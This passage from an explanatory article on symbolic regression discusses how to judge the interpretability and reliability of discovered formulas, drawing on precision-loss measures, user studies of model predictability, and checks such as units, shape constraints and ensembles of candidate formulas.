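The first, which is slightly more accurate, contains sin(sin(cot(−290x))), a term that repeats every time x increases by about 0.01.

Yu and colleagues propose measuring how many digits of precision a formula can lose through rounding. For example, 10000x − 9999x equals x. But at x = 1, an error of one part in a million in the first term changes the answer by 1 per cent, so the formula loses about four digits. Real physical laws typically lose less than one digit, whereas some formulas from symbolic regression lose six to eight. The measure matched the preferences of 108 human experts in 70 per cent of cases. It misses some bad formulas, such as the tanh formula,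 which loses only about 0.6 of a digit on the six planets.

Surveys also suggest that an expression's structure affects how easily people can interpret it. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), people rated long and nested expressions as harder to interpret, and expressions with a few compact blocks as easier. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) uses survey answers to build a readability score, and reports that a search using this score gave significantly better results than one that minimised size.

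The right measure of how understandable an expression is may depend on what the reader wants to do with it. *Beyond Size-Based Metrics* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2025) measures how hard it is to work out the effect of changing one input. Raising x₁ by 1 always adds 1 to x₁ + 3x₂², but its effect on sin(x₁·x₂) depends on both inputs and can be positive or negative, even though the second expression is smaller, with four nodes rather than seven.

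None of these measures depends on what the variables stand for. Even a short formula with a simple structure is hard to understand if x₇ is an unexplained mixture of 1,536 numbers, as in the formulas for language models in the last section.

### Different formulas for the same data

More data can rule out some wrong formulas, but several may still fit. In *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, Fall (2026) ran PySR on 50 slightly noisy points from a quadratic curve, with x between −2 and 2. None of the formulas on the Pareto front was quadratic.

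| Formula | R² from −2 to 2 | R² from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(x − 2.146) − 1.808 | 0.82 | −43.1 |
| sin(0.167x + 0.608)·(x − 3.148) | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Fall reports that PySR selected the first formula. This is a weak example of formulas that fit equally well, because the first formula's error on the training data is seven times the second's. PySR's usual cut-off, 1.5 times the lowest error, would have excluded the first formula. But formulas on the same front often perform very differently outside the training range. In 49 of 100 runs on SRBench problems with known answers, the front contained both a formula with an R² above 0.5 outside that range and one with an R² below −10.

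In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of collisions between atomic nuclei, physicists ran PySR 25 times. Some of the resulting formulas were similar in size and accuracy but produced visibly different surfaces when plotted. Among these, the physicists chose the formula whose surface looked most like a neural network's, because the networks were generally more accurate and varied less between runs. This makes the formula more faithful to the network, but if the network is wrong in some region, the formula is likely to be wrong there too.

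Correlated inputs cause a related problem. Suppose x₂ is always twice x₁ in the data. Then 3x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 1.5x₂ give identical predictions, so no accuracy score on that data can distinguish them. But raising x₁ by 1 while x₂ stays fixed adds 3 to the first formula, 1 to the second and nothing to the third. To find out which is right, a researcher has to change x₁ without changing x₂, or find cases where x₂ is not twice x₁.

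A formula can also include an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. De França and colleagues generated data with 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the result. No method found the correct formula without irrelevant inputs. PySR's best formula included two irrelevant inputs and left out some of the ten that mattered, so it would mislead a reader who took it as a list of causes.

This mistake is older than symbolic regression. Rudin quotes Breiman's complaint that researchers used significance tests on linear models to decide which variables were causes, often without knowing whether the model fitted the data. Checking the fit is necessary, but even a perfect fit isn't enough, as the formulas for x₁ and x₂ show. Claiming to have found a law requires tests under new conditions, and claiming to have found a cause requires evidence of what happens when someone intervenes.

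### Can people predict a readable model or catch its mistakes?

De França and colleagues asked an infectious-disease expert to rate formulas that predicted COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. The expert scored each formula from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model". The benchmark combined trust, accuracy and simplicity into a single score, which ranged from 2.72 for the method E2ET to 5.75 for uDSR. One of uDSR's formulas was a fairly simple linear model with one interaction between variables.

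This is weak evidence about readability. Only one expert rated the formulas, and that expert also saw each formula's accuracy, simplicity score and graphs of its predictions. A high rating could therefore reflect a good graph more than an understandable formula.

Controlled experiments test understanding more directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. Some had a model with two inputs and others had one with eight, and only some could see the weights. A control group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, so any differences between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

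People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected information overload. In their fourth experiment, some people also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. The four experiments included 3,800 people in total. Predicting what a model will do and noticing when it is wrong are separate skills, and displaying the formula may help with the first but hinder the second.

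A smaller experiment had more encouraging results. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained an additive model on too little data, which gave it visible faults such as predicting more bicycle rentals in strong wind. Forty-two people studied its curves and practised on 16 cases with feedback.

| Measure | Participants | Comparison |
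|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on how the model works | 48% | 20% by chance |
| Correct answers on where it makes large errors | 33% | 17% by chance |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 99 | 121 for the model |

People beat the model, but they missed two thirds of its weak spots. Everyone saw the curves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curves helped or whether practice and common sense about cycling were enough. In another small study, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people correctly answered 83 per cent of warm-up questions about a simple artificial additive model whose curves can change with other inputs.

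A short calculation may not be the main thing that makes a model predictable. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People were most accurate when the algorithm followed a single concept, the concept was familiar, and the algorithm applied it as they would. If any of these conditions was not met, they did little better than guessing. Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models, while some that only counted words were unpredictable.

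People can therefore predict the outputs of some black boxes without a formula, and may fail to predict those of a short formula that matches no concept they know. None of these experiments asked people to predict the outputs of formulas found by symbolic regression, so people's understanding of those formulas is still largely untested.

### Checks on a formula

Units can rule out many formulas before anyone checks their accuracy. Suppose a planet's period depends only on its distance a and the strength of the sun's gravity, GM, which has units of km³/s². Dividing a³ by GM leaves s², so the period must be a constant times √(a³/GM), which gives the 3/2 power in Kepler's third law.

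This check doesn't work on standardised data, which have no units. It is also weak if the constants can have any units, because 0.66 could then mean "0.66 per AU", which would make the input to tanh a plain number. Yu and colleagues add that unit checks are hard to use in fields such as sociology, where units are often ambiguous.

Someone who knows the general shape of a relationship can build that shape into the search. Fall describes methods that require a formula to keep rising, or to keep bending upwards, over a whole range of inputs. The tanh formula would meet the first requirement, since tanh always rises. But it starts to bend downwards at about 5.9 AU, between Jupiter and Saturn, so the second would rule it out even without data on Uranus.

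If the shape isn't known in advance, the data near the edges of the training range may suggest it. Fall's method fits a quadratic to the ten points nearest each edge and favours formulas with a similar slope and curvature there. On 20 problems that Fall designed, this raised the share of runs with an R² above 0.5 outside the training range from 14 to 34 per cent. On SRBench problems, the share was 60 per cent with or without it. When there are enough data, holding out the most extreme cases instead of random ones tests extrapolation more directly.

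Repeating the search shows how much the formula depends on chance. Sovrano and colleagues found that testing each candidate function inside the whole network also made the formulas more consistent when they changed the random seed or the settings. *rEGGression* (2025) is a tool for exploring many formulas of similar accuracy before choosing one. But a formula that appears in every run can still be wrong. If the true formula is a cosine and the search allows only arithmetic, every run may return nearly the same polynomial.

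Disagreement between the runs is useful. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) keeps several formulas that a language model helped to find and widens the margin of error where their predictions diverge. On 109 test problems, a score for how well these margins met their target outside the training range rose from 0.58 to 0.83 in one setting and from 0.53 to 0.92 in another. For the six planets, keeping both the tanh formula and a power law would have given a clear warning at Uranus, where their predictions differ by 47 years. But if all the formulas had used tanh, they might have agreed on the wrong answer.
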